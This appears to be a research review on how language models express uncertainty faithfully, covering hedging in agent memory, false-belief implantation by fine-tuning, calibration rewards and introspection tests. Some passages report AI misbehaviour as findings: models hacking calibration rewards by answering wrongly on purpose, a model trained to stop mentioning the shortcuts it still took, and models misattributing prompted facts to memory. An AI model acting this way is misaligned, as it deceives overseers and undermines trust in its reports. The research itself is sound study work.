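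More capable models may do better. Across three hearsay phrases, GPT-5.4 wrongly granted 5% of requests, GPT-5.4 mini 41%, and GPT-4o mini 54%. But GPT-5.4 mini granted none after phrases such as "probably" and "might be".

The effect of a hedge also depends on the task. In a second experiment, an agent approved expenses using a note that overstated the remaining budget. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never granted access on "probably" in the first experiment, wrongly approved 33% of expenses when the note said "probably around" a figure, compared with 38% without the hedge. With "rumor has it", the rate fell to 15%. A hedge on a number may suggest rounding rather than doubt, so Claude's refusal to grant access on "probably" doesn't show that it has a general rule for the word.

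Where the qualifier appears seems to matter too. When Kwon attached an "unverified" tag to mem0's flat notes, five models still wrongly granted 28% to 52% of requests, down from 72% without the tag. When the doubt was part of the claim, as in "Alice is an admin, though this is unverified", the rates were 0% to 27%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different requests and wordings, but it supports Kwon's advice to store the claim itself in tentative form instead of labeling a confident one.

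Wrong grants on hedged remarks fell from 45% to 10% when the note-taking model was instructed to keep the user's hedges and attributions. Notes based on confident remarks stayed confident, so the agent could still act on them. The test was small, and the model still dropped some hedges.

### In training

Researchers use synthetic document fine-tuning to study how models learn claims from text. They have one model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat an invented claim as true, then train a second model on them. "Belief" in these studies means that the trained model answers as if the claim were true.

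Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained models generally applied the claims in related tasks, and kept asserting most of them when told that they had just been trained on something false. The most implausible claims, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity, held up least well.

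*Negation Neglect* (May 2026) tested training models on documents that warn the reader that their claims are false. The models' belief in the fabricated claims rose from 2.5% before training to 88.6% after it, compared with 92.4% when the documents had no warnings. The warnings removed only about 4% of the increase, although anyone reading the documents would have concluded that the claims were false.

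The models mostly learned negation when it was inside the sentence that made the claim. In the log example, a document stating that the job did not fail at 02:14 would mostly teach the model that it didn't fail, but a document that described the failure in detail and added that the account is false would mostly teach it that the job failed.

Training offers a plausible explanation. A model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In "the job did not fail", "not" is part of what the model learns to write about the job. A separate warning doesn't change the sentences about the failure, so the model is still trained to produce them. When a user later asks about the job, the prompt contains no warning, and the model gives the account it was trained to produce.

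The apparent quality of a document's sources also seems to have little effect on whether a model believes it. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known, invented but believable, or missing altogether, and belief was about the same in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

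Earlier research had suggested that models learn to trust sources that look reliable. The 2025 result can be reconciled with this, because every document in that experiment supported the same claim, so the model did not need to learn which sources to prefer. A better test would have reliable and unreliable sources disagree.

Another result suggests that training can make a claim prominent in a model without recording whether the claim is true. Slocum and colleagues told some models that they had recently learned something false, told others that they had recently learned something true, and asked each what it was. The models named the implanted claim at similar rates in both cases. But the training documents had presented the claim as true, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning that it was false would have left some trace in the models.

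### Looking for signs of falsity in the activations

A model that asserts a false claim may still represent the claim as false. Sutradhar and Roger tested this in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (November 2026) while trying to train a single model to believe any statement placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by the tagged fact it assumed.

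The original Qwen3 8B sometimes answered in line with a tagged fact, but it almost always attributed the fact to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger counted this as a failure because they wanted the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. Attributing the fact to the prompt is the right behaviour, however, for someone who relies on source phrases. By their measure, belief in new facts rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

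Training also taught the model to give a false source. In one example, the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. The trained model's reasoning began with a statement that it remembered this, although the claim was in the prompt and contradicted what the model had learned earlier.

The change mostly did not occur in a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it acted on about 90% of the tagged statements, but it usually still said that the claim came from the prompt. It acted on a statement without mentioning the prompt at most 20% of the time.

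To look for hidden disbelief, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that activations in a middle layer would lead the model to write:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ denotes the activations at layer $\ell$, and $J_\ell$ is a matrix that estimates how they affect the final layer. The function norm rescales the result, and $W_U$ converts it into a score for each possible token. The falsity readout measures how highly words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" score while the model processes an answer.

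In the original model, the readout was much higher for answers based on a false tagged fact than for answers with no fact in the prompt. In the trained model, the readout was similar for false and true tagged facts. In models that had learned one false fact through ordinary document fine-tuning, the readout was low for that fact but high for other false facts.

This is moderately good evidence that training changed more than the model's wording. However, Sutradhar and Roger fitted the lens to the original model, so it might miss falsity if training changed how the model represents it. A model could also represent doubt in a way that doesn't make words like "wrong" more likely. The readout therefore can't rule out that the trained model has an internal record that the fact is false.

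An earlier test with probes had a different result for claims in a prompt. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to tell true statements from false ones. The probes usually classified false claims as true, whether the researchers had implanted them through training or only asserted them in a persuasive prompt. When challenged, however, the model often abandoned claims it had only seen in the prompt but usually kept those implanted through training.

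The probe and lens results therefore conflict on whether a model represents a prompted falsehood as false. This may be because the 2025 study used a much larger model and picked the most convincing of 20 prompts, whereas the 2026 study gave a short statement in a tag. But neither measure alone is a dependable test of belief.

### Artificial documents and ordinary pretraining

Pretraining also teaches a model to predict the next token in documents, so if warnings have little effect in fine-tuning, they might have little effect in pretraining too. But the artificial documents differ from ordinary training text in ways that probably exaggerate the problem.

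The training data Slocum and colleagues used differs from ordinary text mainly in its concentration. They typically used 40,000 consistent documents about a single claim, or about 20 million tokens, and belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. In ordinary text, a false claim appears alongside accurate accounts of the same subject, many of which explain why it is wrong. A model trained on both can learn the correct account directly, even if the warnings attached to the false one have no effect.

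Training on so much text about one subject also has side effects. After learning that a drug called Relyvrio had excellent trial results, a model mentioned it when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data and starting each artificial document with a special marker made such mentions less common but did not eliminate them.

There is also direct evidence that ordinary training teaches models to separate fact from fiction. When Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, the original Qwen3 8B could generally tell real entities from famous fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, and from names they had made up. Models fine-tuned on a single false fact lost much of this ability, which is a reason not to treat such fine-tuning as a small-scale version of pretraining.

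This evidence is also limited because Hogwarts appears in many texts about novels and films, which give a model many ways to learn that it is fictional. A model has much less information for judging a claim that appears only a few times, always after "reportedly".

Neither research team trained a model from scratch on text with and without qualifiers. Their artificial documents also provide little evidence about ordinary hedges, because Sutradhar and Roger had an editing model remove hedging before training. A more direct test would be to pretrain small models on two versions of the same text, one with "reportedly" attached to some rare claims and the other with those claims stated as plain facts.

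## Training and prompting models to hedge faithfully

A model can be fine-tuned to hedge using examples of hedged answers, but whether an example is right depends on what that model knows. Suppose a dataset contains the answer "I'm not sure, but Alex van Warmerdam may have written *The Dress*". A model that names van Warmerdam every time it is asked would learn from this to express doubt it doesn't have. If the hedge were removed, a model that doesn't know who wrote *The Dress* would learn to state a guess as fact.

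Labels written in advance can't depend on the confidence of the model being trained. They probably depend on the topic, since people who write such examples will tend to express doubt about obscure films but not capital cities. A model can then fit the data by learning to hedge about obscure films. Yona and colleagues call this difficulty the "bootstrapping paradox". A fixed dataset can teach a model how to word doubt, but the right amount of doubt changes as the model does, so labels that matched the model at the start of training may not match it at the end.

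### How post-training affects confidence

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on sample conversations, train it on people's preferences between answers, and use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a program rewards the better ones. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that pretrained models have well-calibrated internal confidence and that this post-training degrades it. One reason is that post-training tends to concentrate the model's probability on its most likely answers. That would also change intrinsic confidence as researchers usually measure it. If post-training makes a model repeat one answer instead of alternating among three, a flat assertion becomes faithful by that measure, even though the model has learned nothing new about the question.

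Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give a clear example of overconfidence after reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and rewarded it only for correct answers. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. When they asked the model for its confidence, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that got 37% of its answers wrong and wrote "100%" after every answer would get the same three scores.

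The same pattern appeared on six other datasets, where the trained model got 46% of answers wrong and both error scores were 0.46. The original model's ECE on those datasets was 0.40, so training made calibration worse. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.53, but only because the trained model got more answers right.

The evidence on hedges in ordinary language is less consistent. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested two pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found that the tuned versions had slightly higher cMFG, the faithfulness score averaged over confidence levels. With the best simple prompt for each dataset, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 before tuning and 0.60 after it. But across datasets and prompts, the base version's average decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.65 with its average confidence, the highest of any model in the study, while the tuned version's correlation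 was −0.09. A model can raise its cMFG by hedging everything a little, so the correlation is probably the better guide here. For the Qwen pair, both correlations were close to zero.

Customers may want some of this overconfidence. Yona and colleagues consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers and that constant hedging slows people down and makes the model look incompetent. They reply that faithful hedging isn't meant for creative work, and that in a long answer the model can hedge a single date or line of code without getting in the user's way.

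This reply is convincing for long answers but less so for short factual ones, where the hedge may be half the sentence. Human ratings don't resolve this. In the MetaFaith study, people preferred the hedged answers 83% of the time, but the alternatives came from a model also instructed to express uncertainty, and nobody compared the hedged answers with plainly decisive ones.

### Prompts that describe self-awareness

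MetaFaith changes only the prompt, so it needs no training data and can be used with closed models. Liu and colleagues first tested 16 models on 10 datasets, including trivia, mathematics and science questions. When the models weren't asked to express uncertainty, each model's average cMFG was between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of four simple requests for each dataset, it was between 0.50 and 0.62. The wording of the request made little difference. Twelve more elaborate strategies, such as worked examples and step-by-step instructions, improved a model's average by at most 0.08.

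To make hedging more faithful, they had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system instructions. The most successful kind tells the model that it has high "metacognitive sensitivity", meaning it is good at sensing how sure it is, and gives examples of hedged language. Averaged over all ten datasets, these instructions raised cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with no request, and accuracy stayed about the same as with a simple request.

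The researchers also tested leaving out the description of self-awareness. The PopQA scores are below, with ranges showing how scores differed between instructions written by the two models.

| Model | Simple request | Hedging examples only | Full MetaFaith instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
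| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

Hedging examples alone account for half to three-quarters of the improvement, or slightly more for Llama, although Liu and colleagues conclude that the description of self-awareness is crucial. The description does help in every case.

This evaluation could not detect a model that had learned only the style of hedging. A model that worded every answer as "about even" would score 0.75, and none of the models scored higher. Liu and Cohan give some independent reason to suspect uniform hedging. They found that a MetaFaith prompt made a model's confidence differ even less from one hedge to another.

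Comparisons with earlier scores also need care. On the same short hedged answers, Liu and colleagues' judge had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings, while the 2024 scoring set-up had a correlation of only 0.21.

### Adding hedges to a model's own answers

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) base each hedge on the model's own behaviour instead of using fixed labels. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), needs only a model and a set of questions, not their answers. They applied it to three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 5,654 training questions from PopQA.

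For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers from the model. They estimated confidence in each answer from the share of the other nine that didn't contradict it. They then chose a matching hedge, using research on how people interpret such phrases. A confidence of 0.5 became "possible", 0.6 "likely" and 0.85 "very likely". In the more successful version, another model worked the hedge into the sentence. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on all ten hedged answers, including the unlikely ones.

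Training on all the samples should teach the model to hedge without changing which answers it gives. If it named Woody Allen as a film's director in eight of ten samples before training, it should still do so afterwards, but add "quite likely".

| Model | cMFG on PopQA, no request | With a request to hedge | After FUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
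| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The improvement carried over to two other sets of factual questions. OLMo 2 13B scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA, though both ask for short facts, as the training data does. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the dataset. A different set of hedge phrases gave a score of 0.80, so the result doesn't depend on the particular words.

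Wording unrelated to confidence can score at most 0.75. The OLMo results are slightly higher, so the hedges in OLMo's answers must depend on confidence to some degree. The Tülu result is not above 0.75, and neither are the results from a simpler version that put a sentence such as "It is likely" after the answer.

Examples from OLMo 2 13B suggest that the model's hedges depend on the answer as well as the topic. When Eikema and colleagues sampled several answers about who directed the film *Anything Else*, the model called Woody Allen "very likely" and another name "almost impossible". A rule based only on the question would produce the same hedge for both. The hedges could still reflect how plausible each name looks next to the title, and the evaluation can't distinguish this from access to the model's own uncertainty. The hedges were also somewhat unstable, ranging from "quite likely" to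 "certain" for Allen.

The method also produces some strange wording, because it assigns "impossible" or "almost impossible" to answers with a confidence of 0.2 or less. About a third of the 13-billion-parameter model's answers on PopQA used "impossible", and another fifth used "almost impossible". A reader would take "It is impossible that X directed the film" as a denial, but X is the model's answer. The score counts this as faithful, although "this is a guess" would describe the model's state much better.

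FUT solves the problem of fixed labels only for the model that produced the samples. If developers later teach that model new facts, they have to sample it again and make new labels.

### Rewarding a model for judging its own faithfulness

In reinforcement learning, researchers can measure a model's confidence again as training changes the model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) use this to train models to attach a numerical confidence to each sentence. They first fine-tune the model to use the right format. They then have it write several answers to each question and compare each stated confidence with how consistently the model's samples support the sentence. The reward also includes accuracy, calibration against correctness, and format.

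The new element is a second question. The model also has to predict what share of its own confidence scores will turn out to be faithful. Its accuracy at this is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

The training algorithm compares answers within a group and strengthens those with a higher reward than average. For an answer with above-average faithfulness, the strength of the update is

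$$A = (o - \bar{o}) + (f - \bar{f})(1 + Z)$$

where $f$ is the reward for faithfulness, $o$ is the sum of the other rewards, and the bars mark group averages. Answers with below-average faithfulness get no multiplier. Suppose a model predicts that 90% of its scores are faithful and the true figure is 50%. Then $Z$ is 0.84 and the multiplier is 1.84, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. A bad self-assessment therefore costs little, and part of the benefit may simply come from giving faithfulness nearly twice the weight.

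Training used the 1,000 PopQA questions on which the model rated its own hedging most faithful and the 1,000 on which it rated its hedging least faithful. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rewrote the answers with hedges that matched the numbers. The table gives averages over ten datasets and measures faithfulness with cMFG\*, a version of cMFG that adjusts for the range of confidence a model uses.

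| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, cMFG\* | Llama, accuracy | Qwen3 8B, cMFG\* | Qwen, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| The same, rewritten with hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

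These are the highest average faithfulness scores among the methods the study compared. The two trained models also scored higher than much larger models using MetaFaith prompts, including Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70) and GPT-5 (0.61). In the table, FUT also reduced accuracy much more than Eikema and colleagues reported, with Qwen losing 17 points.

Hedging learned through ordinary reinforcement learning transferred poorly to some datasets. After such training on PopQA, Qwen scored 0.75 on that dataset but only 0.20 on HaluEval, which tests detection of false statements, and 0.44 on a set of mathematics word problems. With metacognitive feedback it scored at least 0.82 on all ten datasets. Training on each of three other datasets, one of them mathematics, gave averages of 0.80 or 0.81, so the method doesn't depend on PopQA. A rule such as "hedge about rare names" would not explain this transfer,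 though a general sense of which questions are hard might.

The scores alone can't rule out that a model hedges the same way every time, because a model with a narrow range of confidence can get a high cMFG\* by doing so. If its confidence ran from 0.6 to 1.0, stating 0.8 every time would earn 0.90. But Liu and colleagues also plotted stated confidence against intrinsic confidence on PopQA, and the trained model did similarly well at every level, while FUT and the untrained models did poorly at low confidence. The evaluation can therefore detect uniform hedging, but it can't distinguish sensitivity to an internal state from a broad estimate of difficulty based on the question and answer.

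### Turning repeated answers into a confidence rating

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested a simpler version of this idea on Gemma 3 4B. Cacioli preregistered the procedure and the rules for interpreting it, which makes it harder to present only favourable results. Before this training, the model's confidence ratings were almost useless. Nearly all were at the top of the scale, and their AUROC was 0.55. A linear probe on a middle layer reached 0.84 on the same questions.

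Cacioli had a model answer each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times and converted the number of correct answers into a target rating, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. He then fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer followed by that rating. The original plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training on errors.

The plan failed, with AUROC falling to 0.51 and accuracy dropping from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the rules he had set, he should have stopped the study. The filter had removed nearly all the questions with low ratings, so the remaining 1,107 examples mostly contained "95%", and the model learned to output that figure.

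Cacioli then trained the model again on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. AUROC on new TriviaQA questions rose to 0.77. The ratings were nearly always 5% or 95%, because the model had got most training questions right or wrong every time. Answers rated 95% were correct 77% of the time and answers rated 5% were correct 22% of the time, so the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but were too extreme. Accuracy fell by about as much as in the failed run, which suggests that training on wrong answers was not the main cause of the drop.

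To control for style, Cacioli trained another copy of the model on the same answers with the ratings shuffled between questions. This copy could still learn the format and the mix of high and low ratings, but its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. The successful model must therefore have learned something about which questions go with which rating. As Cacioli acknowledges, that could be surface features that mark questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

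The training transferred weakly to the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, where AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.62. Accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, but the reason is unclear because the training also changed the format of the answers, and a program could read only 66 of the shuffled model's 498 responses.

The title's "self-consistency" is also somewhat misleading, because the target counts how many answers are correct, not how many agree. If the model gives the same wrong name ten times, the target is 5%, whereas FUT would train it to say "certain". Cacioli's ten-sample measure had an AUROC of 0.999 because it was calculated using the answer key, so it is not a realistic standard for a model without one.

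### Rewarding accurate probabilities

A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. Damani and colleagues use the Brier score this way, in a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and its reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

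where $y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct. The reward is $1 - (1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and $-q^2$ otherwise, so the expected reward is

$$E = p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected reward of 0.36, stating 90% gives 0.27, and stating 100% gives 0.20. When $q = p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

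That second property depends on the reward for correctness. With only the Brier penalty, a model that honestly reports 60% confidence receives an average penalty of 0.24, while one that deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence receives none. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this exploit "confidence reward hacking" and shows that it can happen in training on practical datasets. The paper also proves that the combined reward is safe as long as the Brier penalty has no more weight than correctness. If the penalty counts double, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.12, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence has a reward of zero.

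*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by assuming that users have different tolerances for error. Each user wants an answer only if the model's confidence is above a certain threshold, and averaging the reward evenly over all thresholds gives the correctness reward with the Brier penalty.

Damani and colleagues' version of HotpotQA removes none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for each answer. The results for Qwen2.5 7B include a comparison with a separate classifier, a second model trained to predict whether the first one's answers are right:

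| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, six other datasets | AUROC, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On familiar questions, the calibration error nearly disappeared without much loss of accuracy. On new datasets, the error was still large, although the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before. The model also remained overconfident on these datasets when it gave several incompatible answers to the same question, since the confidence it assigned to them often added up to more than 100%.

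An AUROC of 0.69 rules out a model that has learned only to produce modest-looking numbers. But the model could earn much of its reward by noticing from the prompt that a needed paragraph is missing. The classifier, which sees only the text of the question and the first model's reasoning and answer, did almost as well as RLCR on HotpotQA and better on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. Good ratings therefore don't require private access to the model's own uncertainty. RLCR's larger advantage on new datasets suggests such access more strongly, but Damani and colleagues offer several explanations for it, including that the model has practised writing about its uncertainty.

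A more basic problem is that these rewards don't target faithfulness, because they reward stated confidence for matching correctness rather than intrinsic confidence. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all 20 attempts, faithful wording would assert that answer plainly. But the Brier reward favors a confidence rating close to zero if anything about the question or the answer reveals that the model tends to be wrong.

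Most readers would prefer the second result, if the model could achieve it. But training for it favours any cue that predicts errors, even one unrelated to the model's own doubt. *ConfTuner* (2025) continues in this direction by building a Brier-type score into ordinary fine-tuning, with the chance of a correct answer as its target, and *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the combined reward to confidence stated during the reasoning.

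MetaFaith reports that calibrating against correctness can seriously harm faithfulness. Two calibration methods, SAR and FaR, lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score (cMFG) on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21 respectively. These drops are weaker evidence of a conflict between calibration and faithfulness than they appear, because SAR's may come from replacing the confidence estimate. SAR estimates uncertainty from token probabilities, so it shouldn't change how a model words its answers. Temperature scaling, a standard correction fitted to past accuracy, raised cMFG in eight of sixteen comparisons and lowered it in five.

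### Confessions and penalties on reasoning

Joglekar and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models to admit what they had done wrong. The models learned to confess to deliberate safety violations but not to hallucinations, which Yona and colleagues cite as a sign that models often don't represent their factual errors internally.

A model that breaks a rule usually leaves evidence in its own reasoning or actions, which it can reread before confessing, but a false date looks just like a true one. If this difference also matters, confession training might work better for source phrases than for hedges, because an agent that never opened the log could discover this from the record of its commands. Comparing different kinds of error partly tests whether confession is only a style, because a model that had learned to confess indiscriminately should also confess to errors in correct factual answers.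 The failure to transfer doesn't show whether the model's successful confessions depended on its internal state or on visible signs of a violation.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning. The penalty reduced the model's use of words related to shortcuts by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty, so the penalty probably taught the model not to mention them.

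## Experiments that separate learned wording from tracking of an internal state

A model that hedges whenever the prompt contains a rare name can seem to express its confidence faithfully without using any information about that confidence. Yona and colleagues call this a fundamental scientific risk. Hedging on rare names works well in ordinary use because models are usually less sure about obscure people than about famous ones.

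The numbers in this table are invented. One model follows the rare-name rule exactly. The other hedges on 90% of the questions it is unsure about and 10% of the questions it is confident about, whether or not the name is rare.

| Kind of question | Ordinary test | Separated test | Rule-following model hedges | State-tracking model hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare name, model unsure | 90 questions | 50 questions | 100% | 90% |
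| Rare name, model confident | 10 | 50 | 100% | 10% |
| Common name, model unsure | 10 | 50 | 0% | 90% |
| Common name, model confident | 90 | 50 | 0% | 10% |

On the ordinary test, both models hedge on 90 of the 100 questions they are unsure about and 10 of the 100 they are confident about, so no score based on these totals can distinguish them. On the separated test, the state-tracking model hedges at the same rates, while the rule-following model hedges on half the questions in each group. Suppose "unsure" means an intrinsic confidence of 0.5, "confident" means 1, and the judge gives a hedged answer a decisiveness of 0.5. The rule-following model's average faithfulness then falls from 0.95 to 0.75, the same score a model that never hedges would get.

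The separated test works only because the experimenter guessed which cue the model was using. A model that instead hedged on long questions, or on questions about films, might still pass. Researchers therefore also use tests that don't require them to name the cue in advance.

### Changing the activations and leaving the text alone

If researchers change a model's activations but not the text, a rule based only on the text should give the same result, unless the change also disturbs the activations that carry out the rule. Kumaran and colleagues ran this kind of test by swapping activations while keeping the question and answer fixed, which moved the model's confidence ratings up or down.

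*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used a similar method to test whether Anthropic's Claude models can report on their own activations. The prompt told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added a vector for a word such as "dust" to the residual stream. He calculated the vector by subtracting the average activations for other words from those for "Tell me about dust". A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the word. The order mattered because a model that had already written the word could have inferred the injection from its own odd output.

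Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The vectors did not make the model more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", so a general bias toward "yes" does not explain the result. But the result depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

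Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to source phrases, because he asked the model where a word came from. He showed Claude a sentence, forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident. When he injected the "bread" vector while Claude was processing the sentence, Claude more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the forced reply had no similar effect.

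The model's account of where the word came from therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, although the injection made that account false. But the model may not have recalled an intention. The vector could have made "bread" seem to fit the sentence, and the model could have judged that fit when asked. Lindsey accepts that the model might recompute what it would have said, and that there are many possibilities between that and recalling a stored intention.

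Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could pass the detection test by noticing that something is unusual, without recognising that anyone has altered its activations. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not alter its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had matched Claude's pattern of detecting some injections with very few false alarms, also reported injections on these trials. When the researchers offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly reported no intervention.

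According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that open models can detect that something is wrong but often make up the concept.

These replications weaken the case for detailed self-knowledge in open models. They don't settle the question for Claude, which Singh and colleagues could not test because outsiders have no access to its activations. They also apply a stricter standard than hedging needs. By that standard, a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large would not be introspection, however reliable it was. But a hedge produced by a simple threshold on the right activations would still be faithful. A general sense that something is wrong might even be enough for "I'm not sure", but an agent could not use it to tell whether a time came from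 the log or from a guess.

### Comparing a model with an outside observer

If a model has private information about itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same examples. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* by asking models to predict features of a model's response to a given prompt, such as its second character. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on new sets of prompts, without letting them reason first.

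Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% predicting itself and Llama scored 36.6% predicting GPT-4o, so the advantage doesn't come from one model being more capable. More training data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

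Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Afterwards, its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on a memorised description of its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched that behaviour more often than the new one.

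Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out what it would write, such as "Fuji" after "Near the summits of Mount", and then takes the second letter. That requires access to its own computation but not a record of any past state. The model's advantage in predicting its own behavior also disappeared on the task most similar to expressing confidence, predicting whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would influence its answer. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

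A simpler explanation for such advantages is that every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this with 21 open models. The study asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical and compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a close relative, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. The study involved no fine-tuning, so it didn't repeat the 2024 experiment, but Llama and GPT-4o are different enough for resemblance to explain at least some of the gap between them.

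Later results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and found that each model predicted the other's answers as well as the other model predicted its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found an advantage for self-knowledge, since a model's explanation of its answer helped other models predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. But the different model always came from another model family, so an explanation from a more similar model might have helped just as much.

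*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that models had no consistent advantage over other models in predicting whether their own answers were correct, the prediction that matters most for hedging. The models may still consult their internal states, because another model can do equally well if their uncertainty is easy to predict from the question. If a model predicted its own errors clearly better than a near-identical model did, that would be strong evidence of private information, but researchers would still have to show that its hedges depend on that information.

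### Confidence and the decision to answer

A confidence rating that reflects a working internal state should also predict what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this by giving GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. The measure of confidence was the probability it had assigned to its answer the first time, rescaled to match its accuracy. This measure affected abstention about ten times as much as question difficulty, the availability of relevant information, or any feature of the question's wording and topic did.

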